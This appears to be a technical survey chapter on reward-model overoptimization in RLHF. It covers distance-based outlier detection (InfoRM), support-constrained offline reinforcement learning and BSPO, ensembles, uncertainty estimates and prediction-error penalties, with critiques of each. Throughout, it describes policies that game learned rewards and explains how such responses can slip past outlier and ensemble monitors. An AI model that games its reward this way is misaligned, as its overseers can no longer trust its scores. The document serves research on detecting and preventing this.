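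Distance scores can rank examples backward even when the features are informative. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, described tweets by nine features of how a small language model processes them from layer to layer. A classifier trained on labels separated hateful tweets from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.644. Distance from the ordinary tweets, computed on the same features, gave 0.444, so hateful tweets tended to look more normal. Their center was farther away, but they were more tightly clustered. A group's average squared distance is the squared distance of its center plus its total variance. For example, with nine standardized features, ordinary tweets have an average squared distance of 9, while a group whose center is at distance 1.5 and whose variance is half as large averages 2.25 + 4.5 = 6.75.

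Differences in text length can also make a score look better than it is. On spam messages, the AUROC of one competing method that Saghir tested fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when the comparison used texts of similar length. Reversals do not always occur. The distance score ranked in the right direction in five of ten earlier evaluations, and the other five were inconclusive.

Tight clusters are a concern for reward models because optimization often makes a policy's responses more alike. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) used the reward model's features to measure how far the responses of several DPO-trained policies were from the center of its training data. Policies trained with a stronger KL penalty produced responses closer to that center, yet an ensemble of reward models was more uncertain about them. The paper attributes this to the responses' low diversity.

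### InfoRM

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tried to build a feature space in which distance does indicate an unreliable reward. Their reward model, InfoRM, passes each response through an information bottleneck. An encoder gives a mean and standard deviation for each of 128 or 256 dimensions, draws a random value for each, and passes these values to a small network that computes the score. Training maximizes the usual Bradley–Terry objective minus β times the KL divergence between the encoder's output distribution and a standard Gaussian.

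The divergence penalizes information about the response. A number that doesn't depend on the response adds no penalty. One that is centered on 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5, adds 0.82 nats per response. With β at 0.1, that adds 0.16 to the loss for a pair, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing which response the rater chose. Training therefore keeps information that predicts ratings and drops the rest. Spurious cues such as length also predict ratings, so the bottleneck doesn't necessarily remove them, although policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter responses than those trained with a standard reward model.

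Miao and colleagues then collected responses from the starting policy, a language model fine-tuned on example conversations, and computed their mean and covariance in the bottleneck. They measured the Mahalanobis distance of the optimized policy's responses from this group, and used GPT-4 to label the responses that showed reward hacking. They did this with four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on 15 datasets. In every setting, the hacked responses were much farther from the starting policy's responses than the normal ones were. Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate hacked from normal responses in the case they compared.

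The distance has two uses. The first is to measure how much hacking is occurring. If the starting policy's features are Gaussian, squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value for each new response. The Mahalanobis outlier probability is the share of responses with p below 0.01. It stayed low early in training and rose sharply as outliers appeared. The second use is to replace the KL penalty, so that the policy maximizes its score minus γD, with γ around 0.1.

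GPT-4 also judged the trained policies against each other. The table shows the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM with the distance penalty won and lost on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The rest were ties.

| Language model | Against standard reward model with KL, helpful | Same, harmless | Against InfoRM without a penalty, helpful | Same, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 66.3 to 9.6 | 42.8 to 16.1 | 28.2 to 24.2 | 39.2 to 16.3 |
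| Llama3-8B | 71.2 to 6.9 | 42.1 to 18.8 | 25.8 to 20.8 | 43.6 to 17.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.1 to 8.8 | 45.2 to 20.2 | 31.5 to 19.4 | 42.0 to 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8 to 11.3 | 33.9 to 27.1 | 31.5 to 28.1 | 34.8 to 19.6 |

The penalty helped mainly on the harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still declined late in training. On the helpfulness prompts, most of the gain over the standard method came from the new reward model.

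### The starting policy in place of the rated data

InfoRM measures resemblance to the starting policy's outputs, which may not resemble what people rated. In these experiments, the starting policies learned from ShareGPT conversations, while the ratings came from Anthropic's datasets.

Miao and colleagues prove that their penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism, but the proof assumes that the rated responses are independent draws from the starting policy, that the reward is linear, and that the features average zero. The covariance in the ellipsoid penalty is then twice the covariance of the starting policy's responses. Without the first assumption, the two penalties can disagree, as in the earlier example of prose and lists. If the starting policy writes each format half the time, a feature that is 0 for prose and 1 for a list has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Both formats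 are then one standard deviation from the center, so the distance penalty treats them alike. But if raters never compared the two formats, the ellipsoid penalty for switching between them would be very large. The bottleneck could make the problem worse by dropping the feature, because it never helps predict a rating.

### What the outlier test lets through

The 1% threshold depends on the Gaussian assumption. Miao and colleagues enforce that shape by discarding samples outside a high-probability ellipsoid, and they apply a further mapping that makes hacked responses stand out more, so the actual false-alarm rate could be quite different from 1%. In 128 Gaussian dimensions, a typical response is at distance 11.3 and responses are flagged beyond 13.0, so if new prompts raised typical distances by 15%, about half of the responses would be flagged. Conformal calibration would be safer. A developer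 could collect 999 fresh responses from the starting policy and flag any new response whose distance is among the ten largest of the 1,000, which guarantees a false-alarm rate of 1% without assuming any shape. This calibration would not limit how many bad responses go undetected.

A response can pass the distance test even if its score is far higher than any the raters probably saw. Suppose the score is linear in the 128 numbers, as the equivalence proof assumes, and a response scores six standard deviations above the starting policy's average but is otherwise typical. Its squared distance is about 127 + 36 = 163, below the threshold of 168. If scores are Gaussian, the starting policy would write a response that scores this high about once in a billion tries, so raters have almost certainly never checked anything like it. At γ = 0.1, its penalty is only 0.15 larger than a typical response's.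 The hacked responses in the experiments were much farther out, but an optimizer can reach scores this high without going that far.

The labels also limit what the experiments show. The prompt for GPT-4 defined hacking as severe repetition, excessive caution or straying from the question, so a fluent answer that is confidently wrong would not fit the definition. GPT-4 also judged the win rates, and Miao and colleagues had no gold score for comparison. The experiments therefore show that distance detects visibly degenerate answers, which is useful but much narrower than detecting errors in the reward.

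A good response can also be an outlier, since a policy has to write something different to improve on its starting point. Not every high-scoring response from an optimized policy is exploitative, so *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains its detector using direction as well as size. It counts a response as suspicious if the response outscores the preferred answer by moving in a direction poorly aligned with the one that separates preferred from rejected answers.

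### Alarm, penalty or certificate

The strongest case is for using these scores as an alarm. Miao and colleagues stopped training a policy on a standard reward model as the outlier probability rose, and on two datasets with Llama2-7B, this policy did better than one trained with a KL penalty. In robotics, *VLA-FAIL* (2026) detects failing tasks by monitoring the Mahalanobis distance of a robot's observations from the training data. An alarm that misses some problems and raises some false alarms can still be useful if someone investigates when it goes off. But it has to be tested on the reward model in question, because Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model's features did not reliably indicate hacking.

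Using the distance as a penalty improved the trained policies according to GPT-4, but a score that is part of the training objective is no longer independent evidence. Policies trained with the penalty had among the lowest outlier probabilities, as expected, because they were trained to keep that distance small. A developer who uses the distance as a penalty needs a different warning signal, such as the error of a network trained to predict familiar data.

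A certificate can use the distance as a membership test, but the distance does not bound the error. Smoothness would give an error bound only if rated responses were close by. With 128 independent Gaussian features, a typical new response is about 16 standard deviations from a random rated response and still about 12 from the nearest of 100,000.

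## Experiments with support-constrained reinforcement learning

An outlier score such as InfoRM's can indicate that a policy has moved away from the data. Offline reinforcement learning has long tried to prevent this by restricting the policy to actions that appear in the data with some minimum frequency. These restrictions clearly help in simulators, but the datasets used there record correct rewards. Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization applies the idea to language models with learned rewards. It keeps the gold reward rising for longer than KL penalties or ensembles do, but its boundary is a chosen cutoff on single tokens, and it does not bound the reward error within that boundary.

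### Why untried actions look valuable

Q-learning trains the value function Q(s, a) toward the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the recorded reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The maximum is taken over every action, including those nobody took in s′. The network's values for those actions are only extrapolated, and the maximum tends to select values that are too high.

Each guess then feeds into the next target. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step forever and γ is 0.99, so the true value is 100. If the network's estimate for an untried action is 0.5% above its estimate for the recorded one, the target becomes 1 + 0.99 × 1.005 × Q, and the estimate settles at about 198. If the gap is 2%, the estimate grows without limit.

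An agent that overestimates an action can correct the estimate by trying it and seeing the result, but only if it collects its own data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same stream of data, but let only one of them choose the actions. The other did much worse in every trial. Expert data didn't help either, because the agent soon preferred actions the expert had never taken.

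Adding more data of the same kind does not fix inflated value estimates. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained a simulated running robot on expert data and found negative returns alongside huge positive value estimates, however many samples they used. Ordinary methods often did well on data from a random policy, which fits the explanation that unfamiliar actions cause the errors, since a random policy tries every action.

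### Matching the data or staying within its support

One remedy is to keep the learned policy's action probabilities close to those of the behavior policy, which produced the data. Another is to forbid only the actions that the behavior policy almost never takes and let the learned policy choose freely among the rest.

In an example state with 10,000 recorded choices, action A makes up 95% of them and earns a reward of 0.5, while action B makes up 5% and earns 1. If the policy must stay within a KL divergence of 0.1 nats from the data, it can choose B at most 17% of the time, for an average reward of 0.59. A support constraint with a cutoff of 1% lets the policy choose B every time and earn 1.

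Loosening the KL limit to 3.0 nats would let the policy always choose B, but it would also allow a policy that chooses a one-in-a-million action 26% of the time. The support constraint rules that action out. However, it ignores how many examples lie behind a frequency. In a dataset of only 20 choices, B would still make up 5%, but its reward of 1 would come from a single example and could be luck.

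Kumar and colleagues formalize the support constraint as the set of policies that never choose an action with β(a|s) < ε, where β is the behavior policy. They bound the eventual loss by

γ/(1 − γ)² · [ C · (average error of the value updates) + ((1 − γ)/γ) · α ].

C measures how far the permitted policies can depart from the data, and α measures how much performance the constraint loses by excluding good policies. Raising the cutoff ε lowers C and raises α. In the two-action example, a cutoff of 10% would exclude B.

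They also prove that C stays finite under a support constraint, but the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, a cutoff of 1% and a rarest reachable state that makes up a thousandth of the data, it allows C to be 98,000 times its value for the behavior policy. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similarly loose bound on how much a policy can improve on the behavior policy while staying close to it. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and a total variation distance of 0.1, the bound allows an improvement of 2,000, although no return can exceed 100. The case for support constraints therefore rests on examples and experiments.

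### BCQ, BEAR, SPOT and IQL

A developer rarely knows the behavior policy, and so must estimate it or use a method that doesn't require it. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generative model to produce actions like those recorded in a given state. It draws n actions from the model, uses a second network to shift each by at most Φ, and picks the one with the highest Q-value. The method is imitation when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and ordinary Q-learning when both are very large.

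A theorem about BCQ covers problems with finitely many states where each action has one fixed result. In these problems, any policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs can be evaluated without error, and a simplified version of BCQ finds the best such policy. That policy is at least as good as the behavior policy from every recorded state. When actions have random results, the same exactness may require unlimited data.

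BCQ always matched or beat the policy that produced its data in four kinds of simulated robot task. When trained on data from an expert whose actions were random 30% of the time, it did much better than that expert. But *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported that when a single policy had produced the data, existing batch methods failed to outperform it.

Kumar and colleagues thought BCQ stayed too close to imitation. Their method, bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), compares four or five actions from the policy with four or five from the data, using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of difference between samples. Such small samples give little information about frequencies, so the comparison is roughly a test of support. On data from a half-trained policy, this approach did better than even a carefully tuned KL constraint, though returns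 still sometimes declined in long training runs.

Supported policy optimization (SPOT), from *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), estimates the behavior policy's density directly and penalizes actions where it is low. Constraining the policy in every state is impractical when there are infinitely many, so SPOT constrains the average over states. A policy can satisfy this constraint and still choose actions outside the support in some states. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a small density error near a sharp cutoff switches the whole penalty on or off, and that the type of model SPOT uses to estimate density makes considerable errors.

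Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), needs no model of the behavior policy because it never evaluates an action missing from the data. It has three steps, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lays out:

1. Fit a state value V(s) to the Q-values of recorded actions, with a squared error that counts a shortfall τ times and an excess 1 − τ times.
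2. Train Q toward r + γV(s′).
3. Imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that beat V.

As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action, but more slowly when that action is rare. In the two-action example, V is 0.55 at τ = 0.7, 0.66 at τ = 0.9 and 0.92 at τ = 0.99, so IQL still undervalues the rare good action at ordinary settings. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a later method that divides each recorded action's weight by that action's probability under the behavior policy. This removes the bias against rare actions, but the developer again has to estimate that probability.

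### What D4RL showed

*D4RL* (Fu, 2020) introduced the benchmark that made these methods comparable. Earlier tests used data from partly trained agents. D4RL added data from human demonstrators, hand-written controllers and mixtures of policies, and exposed weaknesses that the older tests missed.

Mao and colleagues put the main methods side by side on 15 datasets of simulated robots that run or hop and six in which a robot must find its way through a maze. The maze tasks require joining parts of different recorded routes. These are average scores, with 100 for an expert:

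| Method | Constraint | Running and hopping | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR | support | 38.8 | 23.7 |
| BCQ | support | 64.5 | 23.8 |
| CQL | density | 67.3 | 36.3 |
| TD3+BC | density | 67.5 | 20.0 |
| IQL | recorded actions only | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| SPOT | support | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| ANQ | neighborhoods of recorded actions | 79.6 | 73.6 |

The type of constraint doesn't determine the ranking. SPOT and BEAR are both designed to stay within the support, yet they are 37 points apart on the robot tasks. BEAR also finishes far behind BCQ, which it had beaten in its own paper. IQL is the strictest of the seven methods but comes second in the mazes. How well a method estimates the behavior policy, or avoids having to estimate it, seems to matter at least as much as how much freedom the method allows in principle.

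ANQ, the method of Mao and colleagues, allows actions within some distance of a recorded one, with larger distances around poor actions. As they enlarged these neighborhoods, returns rose and then fell, and the value estimates diverged in some runs, so some boundary is clearly necessary. Small differences in the table, such as SPOT's lead of about 10% over IQL on the robot tasks, call for caution, because *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that each of five changes to IQL's implementation, such as a different learning rate, cut its total score by 14% to 17%.

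*DexDICE* (2026) compares support and distribution constraints in a small gridworld where the exact distributions are known and don't have to be estimated. The support constraint kept returns high and safety costs low in every setting, while the distribution constraint did worse when the safe demonstrations were mediocre. *LASER* (2026) combines a support constraint with a bonus for varied actions and tests the combination on 40 tasks from the newer OGBench benchmark.

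### When the recorded rewards are wrong

All of these datasets contain the simulator's own rewards, so a policy that keeps to recorded actions learns from correct rewards. BCQ's theorem depends on this. A reward model, however, can be wrong even about the responses it was trained on.

The source of error also differs. In RLHF, the language model does try its new responses, and the result of adding a token to a text is always known, so the error lies in the score. Trying an overrated response again doesn't correct the error, since the reward model returns the same score each time. Support constraints still make sense in this setting because they can keep the language model away from responses that the reward model can't score reliably, but they can't correct its scores for familiar responses.

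### Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization

Dai and colleagues treat a language model's response as a sequence of decisions. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action a is the next token. The next-token distribution behind their support test serves as the behavior policy β(a|s). Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) then changes the target for the value function:

- if β(a|s) > 0, the target is r(s, a) + γ · (the policy's average Q in the next state);
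- otherwise the target is Q_min, the lowest value that any sequence of rewards could have.

Suppose an opening phrase has two continuations. The supported one scores 4, and the unsupported one scores 10 because the reward model overrates it. If the policy picks the unsupported one 20% of the time, the opening is worth 5.2 under ordinary reinforcement learning, ignoring discounting. Replacing the unsupported continuation's score with a Q_min of −15 lowers the opening's value to 0.2. Once the policy stops using the unsupported continuation, the opening's value becomes 4, the score the reward model gives the supported text. A KL penalty would also lower the supported continuation's score if the initial model rarely wrote it.

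Repeatedly applying the new target converges to a single value function (Theorem 1). That function assigns Q_min to every unsupported token and never assigns a supported token more than its ordinary value (Theorem 2). If a policy uses only supported tokens, those tokens keep their ordinary values. Improving the policy step by step then raises its performance until it is the best of all supported policies (Theorem 3). Theorem 4 extends the result to a function of the state alone, which is what the software trains.

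"Performance" in Theorem 3 means the total of r, which in RLHF is the learned reward. So the theorem guarantees the supported policy with the highest score from the reward model. If the reward model overrates some supported response, the theorem guarantees that the policy will move toward it.

To estimate β, Dai and colleagues keep the language model's next-token output, which developers usually discard when they build a reward model. Their network, ScoreLM, produces this output alongside the score. Its loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus 0.01 times the error in predicting the tokens of the rated data. ScoreLM predicted preferences about as well as a standard reward model, with little overhead. But because the score and the membership test share features, both can fail together if the network represents a strange response as an ordinary one.

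### Tests against KL penalties and ensembles

Dai and colleagues used the Llama3-8B reward model mentioned earlier as the gold model. They relabeled 30,000 examples with it, then trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those examples. The policy started as Alpaca-7B. They compared BSPO with plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, a version of PPO that holds the proxy score near a preset limit, and two ways of combining four reward models.

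With all three proxies, BSPO reached the highest gold reward, and its gold reward kept rising with the proxy reward. Most of the other methods overoptimized, and as they did, their number of unsupported tokens per response rose steeply, while BSPO's stayed low. BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to decline. This is good evidence that distance from the initial model poorly predicts where this kind of proxy fails.

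The result survived some changes. With 15% of the proxy's labels flipped at random, every method did worse and BSPO still did best. On a second dataset, only BSPO improved the gold reward throughout. Dai and colleagues also trained a reward model on the original preference data, with no gold model involved, and had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies with the initial one. These are the win rates:

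| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score in an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

This test is valuable because the judge, GPT-4o, comes from outside the reward model's family. However, the test covers only two points in training, and GPT-4o may still share some of the reward model's preferences even if its judgments resemble those of a careful reader.

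### What 76% agreement means

In the comparison described at the start, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of supported pairs and 58.10% of unsupported ones. Two further runs gave 71.56% and 74.81% for supported pairs, against 62.25% and 59.01% for unsupported ones. The supported figures are close to the proxy's accuracy on its ordinary test set, so staying inside the region preserves the accuracy the proxy already had. This is useful, but the worst-case theorems concern the harm that a proxy can do even with decent average accuracy.

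Agreement also does not limit the size of the mistakes. Suppose a policy replaces an answer whenever the proxy prefers the new one. If the 76% of choices that are correct each gain 1 point of gold reward and the 24% that are mistakes each lose 4, gold reward falls by 0.2 points on average. Dai and colleagues neither prove nor measure a bound on such errors.

The gap between the two figures is also hard to interpret. Training raises the proxy's score, so late in a run the proxy will score the new response above the initial model's answer on nearly every pair. Its agreement with the gold model is then the share of new responses that the gold model also scores higher. The 58% could mean that unsupported responses are worse, as one would expect late in an overoptimized run, without showing how well the proxy ranks them against each other. Comparing supported responses with each other at the same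 stage of training would be a cleaner test.

Length may contribute as well. One unsupported token makes a whole response unsupported, so longer responses are more likely to be unsupported. If a policy picks an unsupported token once in a thousand, about 10% of its 100-token responses and 39% of its 500-token responses are unsupported. Plain PPO drove responses toward the maximum length in these experiments. The "unsupported" label could therefore partly reflect length, which is a known weakness of reward models even apart from support.

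### A boundary made of single tokens

In the theorems, an action is unsupported when β(a|s) = 0, but a language model gives no token a probability of exactly zero, so Dai and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.0001. Cutoffs of 0.00001 and 0.000001 also worked, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed the improvement. BSPO is therefore fairly robust to the choice, but judging any particular cutoff required measuring the gold reward. A developer without a gold model would have to guess the cutoff or pay for human ratings of the trained policy.

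Once someone has chosen a cutoff, the developer can easily keep the policy inside the region by blocking every token below the cutoff as the model writes. This would reduce the probability of leaving the region to zero. Few methods in this field confine a policy that firmly, but the contents of the region are still a problem.

A response can contain only familiar tokens and still be unlike any rated response. If a 300-token response has two acceptable tokens at each position, about 10⁹⁰ responses pass the test, but the proxy's training data contained at most 60,000. In an answer about medication, "5" and "50" may both be plausible before "milligrams", so the right dose and a dangerous one both count as supported. An answer can also grow one plausible paragraph at a time until it is far longer than any rated response. Gao and colleagues described this exploit in 2022.

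β conditions on all the preceding text, so the test will detect a sentence that would be normal in an essay but is improbable halfway through a computer program. But after a few hundred tokens the preceding text is itself new, and β has to extrapolate just as the reward model does. The test can then fail on repetition, for example, because a looping answer may contain an unlikely token only where the loop begins.

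The test also excludes some responses that the reward model would score accurately. For example, a correct answer may need a surname that never appears in the rated data, and that one token is enough to exclude it. The problem is larger for new prompts. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts may have no supported response at all.

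## Experiments with pessimistic reward models

Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization keeps a policy away from unfamiliar tokens but uses the reward model's scores unchanged for everything else. Pessimistic methods instead lower the score of any response that the reward model may have scored wrongly. Nobody knows how to compute a penalty that is provably at least as large as a neural reward model's error, so experimenters use substitutes, such as the disagreement among several reward models. These substitutes clearly reduce overoptimization, sometimes by a lot, but none is a valid bound, and they fail when a reward model is wrong about a response that they barely penalize.

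### Five reward models instead of one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-reward experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models and ensembles of proxies. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The initial policy wrote pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled them. In one version of the data, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to match roughly how often human raters disagree. The five proxies in each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting weights of their output layer and the order of the data.

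They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, all of which fit Hahami and colleagues' formula. With best-of-N sampling, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 draws, with or without flipped labels. The mean overoptimized when labels were noisy, as expected, since one proxy with a large overestimate can pull up the average. Even so, all three rules ended with higher gold scores than a typical single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

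Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably. The variance among the five proxies helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the proxies' mean, but only by about 20% when the objective also penalized variance. Without the variance penalty, PPO was moving toward responses on which the proxies disagreed.

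The setup favored ensembles in one respect. Unlike in many real pipelines, the rated responses came from the initial policy, so the proxies were trained on data from the region where optimization began.

### What agreement can hide

An ensemble can detect errors only where its members disagree. Suppose raters saw responses of 50 to 300 words, and each extra word in that range added 0.02 to the true reward. Five linear reward models learn slopes of 0.019, 0.020, 0.020, 0.020 and 0.021. Beyond 300 words, readers lose patience and each extra word subtracts 0.02, but all five models still predict an increase.

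| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 5.7 to 6.3 | 6 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 1,000 words | 19 to 21 | 20 | 19 | −8 |

The range of the models' scores grows only from 0.6 for the shorter response to 2 for the longer one, while the error of their mean grows from 0 to 28. Every rule chooses the longer response. The variance of its scores is 0.4, so the variance penalty would need a weight of about 38 to reverse the choice, but Coste and colleagues used weights of 0.1 and 0.5. The spread reflects only how precisely the data determine the slope of a line, so it cannot show whether the reward is linear.

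Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such shared errors with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out ratings, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on the summarization and dialogue tasks, two reward models with different pretraining chose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time, so held-out accuracy did not reveal most of the differences that matter under optimization.

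Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more with each other, and they overrated the responses that the others scored highest. An ensemble of such models is therefore less diverse than it looks. On Reddit summaries, best-of-N with the largest single reward models beat the starting policy on 85.3% of prompts on average. Using five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and using five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. But the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same ratings, so it could make the same mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead judged responses with PaLM 2, which was not trained on those ratings, they found more reward hacking under reinforcement learning.

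Most ensembles share pretraining because pretraining each model separately takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also shared the rest of the network, putting three output heads on it. Its gold reward was similar to that of three complete models, which suggests that the complete models were not very independent of each other. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles of low-rank adapters, which modify the network's inner layers, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads in a comparison of these two lightweight designs.

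Some errors remained even with separate pretraining. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the dialogue data contained lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the answers contained lists, both when training against the ensemble and when training against three of its five members individually. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

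Eisenstein and colleagues plotted these failures for the ensemble's mean, the least cautious rule for combining scores. Using the lowest score instead might have limited the lists, since two members rewarded them less. It would have done little about length, because summaries grew longer under every member.

Taking the minimum score across the ensemble can also fail because comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. One member may therefore score every response to a prompt five points below the others. The minimum is then that member's score, and the other four have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair near zero.

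### Confident and wrong

Ensembles are one of several ways to attach an error bar to a reward. *RewardUQ* compares four methods on the same data:

- 20 small networks that read the features of one frozen language model;
- eight low-rank adapters, each of which modifies the whole language model;
- one model trained with DPO and run 20 times with random parts of its last features switched off;
- a single linear output layer with a Bayesian estimate of the uncertainty in its weights.

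The Bayesian method's uncertainty is nearly the ellipsoid penalty of Zhu and colleagues, but without a baseline response to subtract.

Each method gives every response an interval around its score. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses in a pair do not overlap, and it counts how often confident predictions are right and how often they are wrong. Its ranking score combines the two counts as

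C_right/(a + 0.2(1 − a)) − C_wrong/((1 − a) + 0.2a),

where a is the overall accuracy and C_right and C_wrong are shares of all pairs. Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs, 500 of them confidently, and confidently wrong on 40. Its ranking score is 0.48. A second model with the same accuracy has wider intervals, so it is confidently right on 300 pairs and confidently wrong on 10. It scores only 0.33, although 97% of its confident predictions are right, against 93% for the first model. The ranking suits a developer who wants many usable labels. For a certificate, the second model would be the better choice.

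The experiments used language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, three training datasets and the benchmark RewardBench. No method performed best in every setting. The language model's size and starting weights had the largest effect on performance. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already gone through reward training on about 26 million preference pairs. They did worse than methods that adjust the whole model when the starting model was general-purpose. The Bayesian layer ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the small networks on one dataset. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

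These results fit those of Eisenstein and colleagues. Twenty small networks that use the same frozen features cannot disagree about something the features leave out. Better features make the predictions more accurate and a given amount of disagreement more informative. But the extra reward training also brings in errors from the 26 million earlier comparisons, and an interval computed only from the new data does not cover those errors.

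Most of the methods were reasonably calibrated: their predicted probabilities roughly matched how often raters agreed. For the interval bounds, the calibration measure counts only violations, so even a uselessly wide interval would get a perfect result. More importantly, calibration was averaged over benchmark pairs that nobody had optimized against these models. Optimization selects for confident mistakes, however rare they are. According to the paper, the methods were deliberately not tested inside a reinforcement learning loop, to separate the quality of the error bars from the complications of policy training. The results therefore don't show which method would best restrain a policy.

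### Prediction error as a penalty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a penalty under optimization, using a single reward model. They adapted an idea from exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent earns a bonus for reaching states in which a trained network predicts badly. Yu and colleagues turned the bonus into a penalty. They took the features that a frozen reward model computes at an inner layer, usually the tenth, and trained a second network to predict them from the prompt and response. The squared prediction error should be small on familiar responses and large on strange ones. Best-of-N then selects the response with the highest value of

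score − λ · (prediction error).

The policy was a language model with 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The second network learned from up to 5,000 of its responses to training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. No ratings or correct answers went into this training. Yu and colleagues then tested selection on new GSM8K problems, on the harder math problems of MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The true reward was whether the answer was correct. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

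| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty recovered nearly ten percentage points at N = 512 and also beat the reward model alone at its best N. The second comparison matters because a developer could avoid much of the damage by drawing fewer responses. Yu and colleagues consider the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues too conservative because it limits how far the whole distribution moves and cannot single out the responses that the reward model misjudges.

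Accuracy depended on the choice of features. With a randomly initialized network as the target, as in the original exploration method, it never exceeded 74.9% at N = 512. A more elaborate predictor cut the prediction error by about half, but final accuracy fell from around 82% to 80% or less. Yu and colleagues explain that this predictor had also become good at predicting unfamiliar features. The penalty is therefore far from a valid bound on the reward model's errors, since a better predictor shrinks the penalty without changing those errors.

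Two examples from Yu and colleagues suggest that the penalty responds partly to whether a response includes the final line the instructions asked for, which most ordinary responses contain. In one, the reward model ranked a long solution to a laundry problem first of 1,000 responses, although it reached the wrong answer and omitted that line. The penalty moved it to 996th. In the other, the penalty moved a short, correct solution with the right final line from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues say that the penalty filters out badly formatted responses, some of which contain the right answer. Part of the gain may therefore come from following instructions rather than from better arithmetic.

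### When the reward model makes selection worse

On BigBench-Hard, the reward model was harmful, and the penalty alone was right twice as often as the combination. The response the reward model scored highest was correct 17.3% of the time at the best N, but only 1.7% of the time at N = 512. Yu and colleagues attribute this to spurious patterns that dominate the scores when problems are much harder than those the reward model was trained on.

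A valid penalty would have prevented most of this damage, because it would have been large wherever the score was much too high. The actual penalty was too small on many of the overrated responses, which means they registered as fairly typical in the second network. That network had also not been trained on this kind of problem. Yu and colleagues found that a weight of 0.6 to 0.8 on the penalty, with the rest on the reward model's score, worked best on GSM8K. On BigBench-Hard the best weight in the table is 1, which ignores the reward model's score entirely, and a developer would need an answer key to find this out.

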